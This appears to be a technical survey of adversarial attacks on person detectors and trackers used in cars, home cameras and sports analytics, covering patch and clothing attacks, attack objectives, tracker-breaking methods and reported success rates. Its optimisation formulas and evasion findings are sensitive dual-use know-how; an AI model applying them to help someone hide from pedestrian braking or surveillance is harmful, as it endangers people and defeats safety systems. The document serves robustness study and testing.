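# Adversarial robustness of person detection and tracking in driving, home monitoring and sports analytics

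## How systems detect and follow people, and what an attacker can change

Person detection means finding every person in an image, and person tracking means following those people through a video. Both now rely mainly on neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled images which pixel patterns tend to indicate a person. These networks do well on images that resemble their training set, but they can fail on images that a human would find easy, and an attacker can create such images deliberately. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working under such attacks.

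Very different products use the same few families of models. *SkeleVision* (Das, Peng and Chau, 2022) lists autonomous driving, home security and sports analytics as uses of person tracking. These products use the output in different ways. A car with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) brakes when it predicts a collision with a pedestrian, so it needs people's positions and directions of movement quickly. A home camera system sends an alert when it detects someone. A sports system records each player's identity and position for analysts to use afterwards. If the tracker swaps two people's identity numbers, the car still detects two people in front of it, but the sports record credits one player with another's running.

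### From image to boxes

A person detector takes one frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. It first produces far more candidate boxes than there are people. Adžemović (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, sorts detectors into three families by how they produce these boxes. Proposal-based detectors pick out promising regions and then classify each one. Grid-based detectors, of which the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series is the best known, predict boxes and scores for a whole grid of locations in one pass. Query-based detectors start from a set of learned queries and are trained to match at most one query to each object.

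The conventional output of YOLO26, a recent family of detectors, holds 8,400 candidate boxes per image, according to the developer's own paper, *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Most of these have very low scores, and software drops every box below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually sit on the same person, so a further step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Jocher and colleagues report that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need this step. YOLO26 avoids it in its default output because the model learns to give a single box per object, with at most 300 boxes per image.

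Raising the score threshold removes false alarms but also loses real people. Duplicate removal can also delete real people in crowds, because two people standing close together produce boxes that overlap much as duplicates do. Adžemović notes that engineers have to tune the overlap limit by hand for each domain to avoid deleting valid detections. An attacker can target either step. For example, lowering a person's score from 0.60 to 0.45 is enough to remove them from the output of a detector with a threshold of 0.5, even though the network still located them correctly.

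### Measuring a detector

Evaluators check a predicted box by comparing it with a box that a human drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a person's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels, the total area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, and the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.6. If the error is 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33.

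Under a common rule, a detection is correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. By that rule, the second box produces two errors. It is a false alarm because it matches nobody, and the person counts as a missed detection because no box matches them. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real people that the detector finds.

Average precision combines the two over all possible thresholds. Suppose a test set contains four people, and the detector returns five boxes, which the evaluator ranks by confidence:

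| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines average precision as the area under the curve of precision against recall. The usual calculation smooths the curve by taking, at each level of recall, the highest precision at that level or above. Here that gives a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero after that, because the detector never finds the fourth person. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The published figure for COCO, a public set of labelled photographs that most detector papers use, is stricter. It averages over all object categories and over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95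 (*Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection*, 2018). The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on this measure, but these scores do not give the share of pedestrians found.

If an attacker lowers the score of the third correct box from 0.60 to 0.20, the box drops to the bottom of the ranking and average precision falls only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65. But in a product that runs at a threshold of 0.5, the number of missed people doubles from one to two. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that average precision is meant for comparing algorithms and gives fairly little information about the absolute performance of a particular configuration. It also suggests that recall may be the more useful measure in autonomy, where a miss is often worse than a false alarm. For a robustness test, it seems safer to report misses and false alarms at the threshold the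 product uses.

### Following one person

Single-object tracking follows one person whom a user or another program marked in the first frame. In template matching, a common method, the tracker crops the marked person from the first frame, and a network turns this template into a map of features. For each later frame, the tracker crops a larger window around the person's last predicted position, runs it through the same network, and finds where the features best match the template. SiamRPN, a widely used tracker of this kind, has a template 127 pixels square and a window 255 pixels square in the version Das and colleagues describe. A second part of the network places reference boxes over the window, scores each as target or background, and adjusts the edges. Evaluators usually report the mean IoU over all frames.

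A tracker that uses the box from the last frame to place its search window can carry an error from one frame to the next, unlike a detector that processes each frame separately. An error in the box shifts the next window, and a large enough error leaves the person outside it. The tracker may then keep returning boxes with high confidence scores on something else.

### Following everyone

Multi-object tracking follows all the people in view and gives each an identity number. The dominant approach is tracking by detection, in which a detector draws boxes around people in every frame and a separate program links the boxes over time. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes SORT, the basic method that most later trackers of this type build on.

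SORT first predicts where each known person should be, using a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a noisy measurement and gives more weight to the less uncertain of the two. If the centre of a person's box is at pixel 200 and has been moving right by 5 pixels a frame, the filter predicts 205 for the next frame. If the detector then returns a box centred at 209 and the filter gives both equal weight, the new estimate is 207, and the estimated speed rises a little. SORT keeps seven numbers per person: the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, the box's area and shape, and the rates at which the first three change.

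SORT then computes the IoU between every predicted box and every detection, and uses the Hungarian algorithm, a classical method for assignment problems, to find the pairing with the highest total IoU. It discards pairs whose overlap is too small. A matched detection updates its track. An unmatched detection starts a provisional track, which has to match again over several frames (three by default, according to Adžemović) before the tracker confirms it. An unmatched track continues on prediction alone, and the tracker deletes it after a set number of misses.

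Bewley and colleagues set that number to one, so a single missed detection ends the track and the person returns some frames later under a new ID. They chose this setting because constant speed is a poor model of how people move and because recovering lost identities was outside their aim, so it shouldn't be taken as a recommendation for safety products. The setting shows how directly a detector's errors can pass into the tracker. Better detection also improved their tracking results. With the tracker unchanged, replacing an older pedestrian detector with a neural network raised the tracking accuracy score on their validation videos from 15.1 to 34.0. An attacker can achieve much of what they might want from a tracker by attacking the detector, though researchers have also built attacks on the matching step itself.

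Later trackers tolerate more missed detections. Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, added appearance to the matching in a tracker now known as DeepSORT. A second network reduces the image inside each box to a descriptor of 128 numbers, which should be similar for two images of the same person. DeepSORT stores the last 100 descriptors for each track and compares a new detection with the closest of them. In the main experiments, the Kalman filter only rules out detections in implausible places, and appearance alone decides the match among the rest. DeepSORT also keeps a lost person's track for up to 30 frames, or one second of video at 30 frames a second.

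On MOT16, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, Deep SORT reduced identity switches from SORT's 1,423 to 781 and missed detections from 63,245 to 56,668. False alarms rose from 8,698 to 12,852. Wojke and colleagues traced these mostly to sporadic false detections on stationary parts of the scene, which Deep SORT's longer memory joined into tracks. A longer memory therefore helps a tracker keep following a person when detections are missed, but it also lets false detections persist as tracks. Appearance matching also helps less when people look alike, as team-mates in uniform do.

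*ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the detection boxes that most trackers discard for scoring below a threshold. For example, when a person walks behind somebody else, their score may drop from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1. ByteTrack matches high-scoring boxes to tracks first, then tries to match low-scoring boxes to the remaining tracks. This second step uses overlap alone, because appearance is unreliable when a person is blurred or partly hidden. Low-scoring boxes that match no track are treated as background. On one validation set, ByteTrack produced 159 identity switches, compared with 291 for SORT. However, *ByteTraX* (2026) describes frequent identity reassignments in ByteTrack's default configuration, because scores still influence the matching and tracks break when scores fluctuate. An attacker who can make a score fluctuate without pushing it to zero may therefore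 still disrupt identities.

Tracking has its own accuracy measures, and some can hide this kind of error. For example, a player might be in view for 100 frames and detected perfectly in all of them, but the tracker gives the player a new number halfway through. MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy) adds up misses, false alarms and identity switches, divides by the number of true boxes, and subtracts the result from 1, so one switch gives 0.99. IDF1 measures how much of the player's path a single identity covers, and gives 0.50. HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy) takes the geometric mean of a detection score, here 1, and an association score, here 0.5, which gives 0.71. A requirement based only on MOTA would accept this tracker for sports records, even though it would assign half of the player's match to someone else.

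### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. This definition and most of the terms below follow *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a survey by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021). In the original form of the attack, the attacker adds a small disturbance ρ to an image I so that the model's output for I + ρ differs from its correct output for I. The size of ρ stays below a limit η, which keeps the disturbance invisible to humans. An adversarial patch has no such limit and can be plainly visible, but it covers only part of the scene.

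A digital attack changes the image data, so the attacker needs access to the camera's output or the software that processes it. A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera, for instance with a printed pattern, a garment or a light, and needs no access to the device. Physical attacks are harder to make work because the same object has to make the model fail from several distances and angles and in changing light, whereas a digital attacker can compute a new disturbance for every frame.

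In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge. Some black-box attackers can still send pictures to the model and observe its answers, as anyone who buys the product may be able to do. Others have no access to the model and rely on transfer, which means building an attack on one model and using it against another. Transfer matters a good deal here because many products may start from the same few published detectors. Partial knowledge falls between white-box and black-box, and papers label it inconsistently (Akhtar and colleagues call it white-box), so it is worth checking what the attacker in an experiment knew.

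### What a threat model has to state

Akhtar and colleagues define a threat model as the adversarial conditions that designers assume when they build and test a defence. The threat model for a product on sale needs to be stated explicitly, and five parts seem necessary.

The attacker's goal is a particular wrong output: a person without a box, a box without a person, a box in the wrong place, or an identity on the wrong person. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the model and any defence. Access covers what they can change, whether their own clothing, objects in the scene, the video stream or the training data. Resources include money, skill and the number of attempts. An attack that works one time in twenty may be practical for somebody who can rehearse for weeks but useless to somebody with one chance. Attackers also risk being caught, and the camera may record a physical attacker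 during the attack, along with the pattern they carry.

A usable threat model might describe a person on foot who wants a detector to return no box for them during a ten-metre walk. They know which family of detector is in use but not its exact parameters, and they can change only their clothes. They will spend a few hundred dollars and a few weekends, and they accept that the camera will record them. A tester can build a trial from these details, nearly all of which are missing from a claim such as "robust to adversarial patches".

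### From a wrong box to a wrong action

Most failures have no attacker behind them. *In Pursuit of Many*, a review of tracking systems by Bashar, Islam and colleagues that covers work up to 2025, lists ordinary causes such as people hidden behind others, poor light, motion blur, cluttered backgrounds and people who look alike. An attack can cause the same drop in a detection score, for example from 0.8 to 0.1, so the tracker cannot identify the cause from the score alone.

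An attack can make a detector miss a person for longer than ordinary errors do. If a detector misses a person in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of 30 misses in a row is 10⁻³⁰. Real misses are not independent, since a person behind a van stays there for a while, but they tend to end. A pattern on someone's jacket is present in every frame, so the misses it causes can persist. An attacker can also look for the distance, angle and lighting in which the model is weakest, so the average miss rate on ordinary footage does not limit how often a deliberate attack will succeed.

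A model error on one frame also does not necessarily cause a system-level failure, meaning a wrong action by the whole product, such as not braking or not raising an alarm. For example, ByteTrack deletes a track after more than 30 missed frames. If an attack hides a person in nine of every ten frames over 300 frames, the track may well survive, because the detection in every tenth frame renews it, provided the predicted box still overlaps the new one. If a second attack hides the person for only 31 consecutive frames of the 300, the tracker is certain to delete the track, even though this attack succeeds on about 10% of frames and the first succeeds on 90%. The first attack still has an effect, since ByteTrack outputs no box for a person while the track is lost. Whether a flickering box stops a car from braking or a camera from sending an alert depends on the software that processes the tracker's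 output.

A system can also fail when its detector works. For example, a car can detect a pedestrian correctly and still brake too late. Even when a system fails, harm may not follow. A car that fails to brake hurts nobody if the pedestrian steps back, and an alarm that stays silent does little harm if the person at the door was a neighbour. An attack success rate measured on frames is evidence about the model. Showing that the attack would lead to an injury, a burglary or a false result requires separate evidence about the product and its surroundings.

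## Patches and clothing that hide a person from a detector

A printed pattern can hide a person from a detector by lowering their detection score below the product's threshold. Researchers have tested such patterns since 2019, first on flat boards and later on clothing, and report success rates from 0% to 100%. Part of that range reflects progress, but much of it comes from differences in what the tests measured, so the test set-ups matter as much as the rates when comparing results.

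### What the optimisation does

Engineers train a detector by adjusting the network's weights until it finds the people in a set of images. An attacker keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of a patch until the network finds fewer people. At each step, software places the current patch on images of people, runs the detector, calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the detection score, and changes the pixels slightly to lower it. This is a white-box attack because the calculation uses the network's weights, although the finished patch may also work against other models.

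In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set out an objective for this. Most later methods resemble it, according to Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. With the simulated views written out, the attacker looks for the patch P that gives the lowest value of

L(P) = E[max(s₁, …, sₙ)] + α · NPS(P) + β · TV(P)

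The first term is the attack objective, where s₁ to sₙ are the detector's scores for its n candidate boxes. It uses the maximum score because a single box above the threshold is enough for the detector to report the person. E is the average over many images and random simulated views, in which software rotates and rescales the patch, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. Without this averaging, the patch would tend to work only in the images the attacker used to design it.

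NPS is the non-printability score. It measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour that a printer can produce, and adds up these distances. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(P) = Σ √[(p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²]

where p(i, j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.2 whose two neighbours are 0.2 and 0.5 adds 0.3 to the sum, and a pixel with identical neighbours adds nothing. This favours smooth patterns, which printers and cameras reproduce better than fine noise. The weights α and β set how much attacking strength the attacker gives up for a pattern that survives printing and filming.

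Because the first term is an average, a low value doesn't mean that the patch works from every view. Suppose a person's scores in four simulated views are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and an update to the patch changes them to 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average falls from 0.55 to 0.43, so the optimisation accepts the update. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds the person in the first view, but an attacker who can choose where to stand will use the other three.

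### The 2019 experiment

Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, build and pose, so a single patch has to work on many different targets. Thys and colleagues wanted a patch about 40 cm square that an intruder could hold in front of their body. They attacked YOLOv2, which gives each candidate box one score for whether it contains an object and another for the object's class. They ran the detector on INRIA, a public set of pedestrian photographs, to locate people. They then placed the patch digitally at a fixed position in each box and optimised it to lower one or both scores.

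The recall figures below use a threshold of 0.4, which the researchers chose from the detector's results on unpatched images.

| Patch | Average precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Random noise | 94.0 | 87.1 |
| Optimised against the class score | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| Optimised against both scores | 42.8 | 39.3 |
| Optimised against the object score | 25.5 | 26.5 |

The first row is 100% by construction, because the correct answers were YOLOv2's own boxes on the unpatched images, which exclude anyone it missed. The best patch hid about 74% of the people the detector would otherwise have found. A patch of random noise, which served as a control, hid 13%, presumably in part by covering some of the body, so the optimisation doesn't account for the whole effect.

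The class score was a poor target. Lowering it tended to switch the label from person to another class, and one patch that included the class score in its objective resembled a teddy bear. This kind of patch also transfers less well to models that were not trained on the other class.

All the figures in the table come from digitally patched images. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch and filmed people holding it. They judged that it worked quite well as long as it was held in the right place, but gave no success rate. Their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a proposal-based detector with a very different design.

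### From boards to clothing

A board hides its carrier only while it faces the camera, and carrying one is conspicuous. Clothing solves both problems but folds and stretches as the person moves. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the methods that followed. Two attacks from 2020, AdvT-shirt and AdvCloak, smoothly bent the pattern in the simulated views to imitate the way fabric deforms. A 2022 attack, AdvTexture, produced a pattern that can repeat across a whole garment, so that some of it faces the camera from every side.

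Later work tried to make the clothing look ordinary. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built a camouflage texture from small tiles, optimising both the tiles and their arrangement. They rendered a 3D model of a person in front of 912 street scenes, each in sun, rain, dusk and night versions, and used 1,216 of the resulting 3,648 images for testing. In this digital test on rendered images, the average success rate was 86.2% across detectors ranging from older designs to YOLO26.

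Attackers can also use materials that change how a person appears to a thermal camera. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers wore such clothing in front of a thermal camera connected to YOLOv9, and the attack succeeded in 80.1% of cases indoors and 76.9% outdoors. With ordinary clothes, the detector missed people in 7.1% of cases indoors and 8.4% outdoors. Clothing with a random pattern raised these rates to 26.5% and 23.0%, which shows that an unusual garment causes some misses even without optimisation. Adding a normal camera to the thermal one may not remove the weakness. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports clothing that evaded several detectors that combine both kinds of image, in a test with 116 videos of volunteers in groups of two to four.

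### Simulating bodies, fabric and light

*AdvReal* (2025) uses a more realistic simulation to address the difficulties of attacking detectors in the physical world. It optimises a patch jointly on INRIA photographs with the patch pasted on and on rendered 3D people whose clothes have realistic folds. Software matches each rendered person to the perspective and light of a street scene. The attack counts as successful if the detector's box has an IoU below 0.5 with the true box, or if its confidence is below 0.5.

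In the rendered scenes, a patch optimised on YOLOv2 succeeded against that detector in 89.4% of cases, while plain white, grey and noise patches succeeded in about 1% or less. The 2019 patch succeeded in 33.6% of cases in the same scenes, less than half the rate implied by the recall figures from its original test. AdvCaT, a natural-looking camouflage from 2023, scored 0%, which *AdvReal* attributes to a fine texture that disappears at realistic distances and resolutions.

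For the physical test, people wore tops and trousers covered with copies of each patch, and the researchers photographed each pattern 111 times across distances of 2, 3 and 4 metres. The number of people does not appear in the paper. The detector was YOLOv5. Some of the success rates, in per cent, were:

| Pattern | Good light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | Poor light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
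| 2019 patch | 81 | 35 | 27 | 35 | 13 | 11 |
| T-SEA, a 2023 attack designed for transfer | 84 | 94 | 81 | 90 | 95 | 98 |
| AdvReal, optimised on YOLOv2 | 81 | 93 | 97 | 94 | 94 | 34 |
| AdvReal, optimised on YOLOv5 | 84 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 91 |

The newer patterns hold up better over these distances than the 2019 patch. But the paper's claim that its method stays stable is too strong, since the version optimised on YOLOv2 dropped from 97% to 34% at 4 metres in poor light. The comparison also lacks ordinary clothing, so the detector's normal error rate at each distance is unknown. With about 37 photographs per distance, one photograph changes the result by nearly three percentage points. The simulation covered camera distances of 1 to 4 metres, and the experiment does not show how the patterns perform further away.

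The 70.13% success rate against YOLOv12 comes from the digital experiment, although the abstract lists it as a result "in physical scenarios". In that experiment, YOLOv12 was one of seven detectors that the patch had not been optimised on.

### Attacking three outputs together

A detector can sometimes recover from an attack on a single output. If a patch lowers the score of one box, a neighbouring box on the same person may still survive. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, attack three parts of the detector at once with a method they call TriPatch. The first term of their objective lowers the average confidence of all person boxes above a set score. The second lowers the overlap between confident boxes and the person's true box, which pushes boxes off the person. The third targets duplicate removal and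 adds up, over pairs of high-scoring boxes i and j,

log(1 + exp(IoUᵢⱼ − τ)) · cᵢ · cⱼ

where IoUᵢⱼ is the overlap of the two boxes, cᵢ and cⱼ are their confidence scores, and τ is the overlap at which the detector treats boxes as duplicates. A fourth term keeps the patch smooth and its brightness moderate.

It is not entirely clear how the third term helps. Yan and colleagues write that it makes boxes more likely to be removed as duplicates, but the formula gives lower values when boxes move apart, and boxes that are further apart are less likely to count as duplicates. The term may help because it also lowers the boxes' confidence. Whatever the reason, removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack on YOLOv5. The third may matter less for detectors such as YOLO26, whose default output involves no duplicate removal.

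The digital tests covered eight detectors and again used each detector's own boxes on clean images as the correct answers. On INRIA, when each patch attacked the detector used to create it, mean average precision fell from 100% to 0.9% for YOLOv2, 7.0% for YOLOv9 and 28.4% for Faster R-CNN. The 2019 method reduced it to 5.7%, 15.8% and 39.4%. Although the paper describes its attacker as having no knowledge of the model, these strongest results are white-box. Mean average precision stayed below 45% across all combinations of source and target detector.

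In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, either facing it or turned 30 degrees to one side. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. They do not say how many people took part or which detector they used, and they show the success rates only in a chart. The effect was strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the person faced the camera. With only 20 trials per combination, the true success rate could be as low as about 86% (at 95% confidence) even if every trial succeeded, assuming the trials are independent. Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as typical of long-range surveillance, but that seems very short for most uses of a person detector.

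### Transfer to unfamiliar detectors

In the digital test of *AdvReal*, the patch made for YOLOv2 had a success rate of 89% on that detector and between 67% and 78% on five later YOLO models. The rate was lower still on detectors from other families, at 59% on the query-based Deformable DETR and 51% on Faster R-CNN.

Optimising one patch against several detectors at once should make it less specific to any of them. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called AdvAD, which uses YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. AdvAD adjusts the weight of each detector during the optimisation so that the one with the larger loss does not dominate. It also blanks out random parts of the patch, which spreads the patch's effect over a larger area.

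Zhu and colleagues tested AdvAD on only one detector, SSD, that they had not used to make the patch. On COCO photographs, AdvAD reduced SSD's mean average precision to 32.1%, compared with 37.5% for the 2019 method and 52.1% for a blank white patch. When they included SSD in the optimisation, the figure was between 21.0% and 30.7%, depending on which other detectors they used. The attack was therefore weaker on an unseen detector but kept much of its effect. However, results from one unseen detector are weak evidence for a general claim about transfer, and the improvement over the 2019 method is only about five percentage points.

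These averages also cover every object class in the dataset, from people to furniture, so they do not show what share of people the detector missed. Zhu and colleagues claim high success rates in the physical world, but their evidence is qualitative. They show pictures of printed patches on vehicles and people but give no figures for success rates, distances or number of participants.

### Why digital success shrinks in the physical world

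A digital test inserts an exact copy of the patch into a finished image. In a physical test, the printer, fabric, light and camera all change the pattern before the detector processes it. The penalty for unprintable colours addresses only the changes made by the printer.

The camera captures less of a patch's fine detail as distance increases. If a patch is 300 pixels wide in the attacker's file but 30 in the camera's image, each pixel of the image averages about 100 pixels of the original. Bagley and colleagues describe how this mixing of colours weakens the attack, and they group the patch's pixels into larger areas of uniform colour to limit the loss. The thermal clothing described above quickly became less effective beyond 8 metres. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 types of patch against defended detectors, and their average precision recovered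 from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres. These distances are specific to the camera and lens used in each test. A lens with a longer focal length would restore the lost detail, so the person's height in pixels is probably a better way to compare tests.

Pose and viewing angle change which part of the pattern the camera records. *AdvReal* tested each patch physically with ten videos of full turns. Success was highest from the front and back and dropped from the side, where less of the pattern and more of the person's ordinary outline is visible. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports averages over full turns by two actors. Such an average is a fair summary for someone walking about freely, but it understates the risk from an attacker who knows where the camera is and can keep facing it.

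Simulated lighting is a poor test of how a patch performs under real lighting. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh changed the colour of a room with an adjustable lamp and trained a small network to reproduce each change in software as closely as possible. With the patch in the scene, YOLOv3 reached a mean average precision of 0.40 under the real coloured light and 0.14 in the matched digital version, so the digital test made the attack look much stronger than it was. The real patch had almost no effect under some lamp colours, from about 200 to 300 degrees on the colour wheel, while the digital version showed no equally clear loss of effect. Strong light also disabled the real patch once parts of the image became overexposed, but did not affect the digital one.

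The patch in this experiment stood in the scene, next to household objects and a picture of a person. Nobody wore it, so the size of the gap may be different for clothing, but the reason for the gap probably still applies. A software filter shifts every pixel by the same rule, whereas coloured light interacts differently with each ink and material.

Finally, the camera reduces noise, corrects colours and adjusts contrast before any software receives the image, and each manufacturer does this differently. Wei and colleagues photographed one person with a patch and another without, using two cameras and four smartphones, and took 20 images per patch with each device. The attacker knew the detector, a version of YOLOv5. The 2019 patch succeeded in 35% of the Canon images and in none of the iPhone images. The scores for the person without a patch barely changed between devices.

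The study then included the camera in the optimisation. A network simulates the camera's processing, and the procedure alternates between changing the patch to strengthen the attack and changing the camera settings to weaken it. The resulting patch succeeded in 90% to 100% of images on every device, compared with 55% to 85% without the simulated camera. A product's image processing may therefore stop patches designed without accounting for it, but this study gives little reason to rely on it for protection.

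### What the success rates count

Two tests of the T-SEA attack gave very different results. *AdvReal* reports that it succeeded in 81% to 98% of photographs against YOLOv5, while Wei and colleagues found 0% to 5% against a version of the same detector. In *AdvReal*, patches covered the clothes, whereas Wei and colleagues used a single patch whose size was a fifth of the person's height. The studies also defined a detection differently. T-SEA often makes a detector draw several poorly placed boxes on a person. Wei and colleagues count the person as detected even if the box covers only half of the body, but many such boxes count as misses under the IoU limit of 0.5 in *AdvReal*.

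The same rule affects AdvReal's own results. Its patch for Faster R-CNN succeeded in 99.6% of rendered images at an IoU limit of 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly complete suppression of the detector's output. With the limit at 0.1, the rate was 6.7%. In most of the images, then, the detector still returned a box on some part of the person, though the box was badly placed and could mislead a program that estimates distance or size. Against YOLOv2, the attack hid more people completely, with 45% success at the limit of 0.1.

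Most of these rates also treat each frame separately. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of camouflage clothing outdoors, defines success as the share of frames in which the detector misses the person. Many brief misses and one long gap in detection can produce the same rate, but they affect a tracker differently. Some researchers now measure the longest gap as well. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, missed a pedestrian with a printed patch for more than two seconds straight as a car covered the last four metres.

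## Attacks that make a tracker lose or confuse people

A tracker keeps following a person through short gaps in detection, so an attacker has to either hide the person for longer than the tracker keeps a lost track or disrupt the matching between detection boxes and tracks. Some of these attacks require control of the video feed, while others need only clothing or a way of walking, so they are very different threats even when they cause the same error.

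### How long a person has to stay hidden

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, use a tracker that, at 30 frames a second, keeps a lost track for 60 frames (two seconds) and starts a new one after six frames (0.2 seconds) of steady detection.

Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a person in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The chance that the detector misses the person in k particular frames in a row is then pᵏ. For 60 frames, this is about 30% at p = 0.98 but only 0.2% at p = 0.9.

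The longer a person stays in view, the more chances the attack has to cause k misses in a row. Let p be the probability that the detector misses the person in any one frame, independently of other frames, and let E(k) be the average number of frames until the first run of k misses. After k − 1 misses in a row, the next frame either completes the run or resets the count to zero, so E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) · E(k), which gives E(k) = (p⁻ᵏ − 1) / (1 − p).

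| Share of frames missed | Chance that 60 given frames are all misses | Average wait for a run of 60, at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 5% | 14 seconds |
| 98% | 30% | 4 seconds |
| 99% | 55% | 3 seconds |

An attack that works in 90% of frames is unlikely to make a tracker lose somebody who crosses the picture in five seconds, but it could make the tracker lose somebody who stands there for several minutes.

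These figures are only a first estimate, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose, distance and light, so misses cluster. For example, a printed jacket might hide its wearer in 99.9% of frames while they face the camera and in 80% while they are turned away. If they spend half the time in each position, the jacket hides them in about 90% of frames overall. But during any two seconds in which they face the camera, the chance that it hides them in all 60 frames is 0.999⁶⁰, or 94%, rather than the 0.2% implied by a constant 90% rate.

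Jia and colleagues state that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate of at least 98% to affect the tracker, a figure that comes from 59/60, or 98.3%. If the miss rate over a long video is higher than 59/60, a run of 60 misses must occur somewhere, because avoiding one takes at least one detection in every 60 frames. Below that rate, such a run can still occur, depending on how the misses are spaced, so the figure is not a true minimum. It is also not the chance of deleting a track, which would be about 37% at that rate if frames were independent.

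### Clothing designed to cause long gaps

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed clothing that tries to make the misses consecutive. The intended target is a roadside or surveillance camera that looks down on pedestrians. The attacker needs full knowledge of some detector in order to optimise the pattern, but no access to the camera or its video. Like other patch attacks, the method lowers the detector's score for the person. It also adds a term for a sequence of T frames:

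L = 1 − Σ wₜSₜ / Σ wₜ

Sₜ is close to 1 if the person's score in frame t is well below the detection threshold, and close to 0 if it is well above. The weight wₜ depends on the misses just before frame t. Leaving out a factor for the frame's position in the sequence, it is

wₜ = 1 + λ · Σ (Sᵢ · Sᵢ₊₁ · … · Sₜ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to t − 1

where λ sets how much an unbroken run counts. Take λ = 1 and suppose the detector missed the person in frames 1, 2 and 3. All three products equal 1, so frame 4 has a weight of 4. If the detector found the person in frame 3, every product contains a zero and the weight of frame 4 is 1. A detection that ends a run of three misses thus costs the attacker four times as much as one that follows another detection.

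The optimisation used sequences of eight frames, far fewer than the 30 frames for which DeepSORT or ByteTrack keeps a lost track. Gaps longer than eight frames therefore depend on the pattern working well in general. Adding the term raised the success rate on a small version of YOLOv5 from 82.8% to 85.4%, and from 86.4% to 89.9% when the method's other components were present. These rates count frames, so they do not measure how much the term lengthened the gaps.

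The tracker results report gaps and appear to come from simulated video. They compare ordinary clothing with AdvSerial and the earlier AdvReal pattern.

| Tracker | Longest gap in frames: ordinary clothing | AdvReal | AdvSerial | Tracking failure rate with AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 10 | 39 | 74 | 56.7% |
| ByteTrack | 8 | 17 | 47 | 89.5% |
| QDTrack | 13 | 12 | 13 | 29.2% |
| SiamRPN++ | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.2% |

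DeepSORT's longest gap, 74 frames, lasts about two and a half seconds at 30 frames a second, which is long enough for the tracker to delete the track. ByteTrack's longest gap, 47 frames, also exceeds its usual limit of 30. ByteTrack failed more often than DeepSORT, but its longest gap was shorter, so the failure rate alone would be a poor guide to how long someone stays lost.

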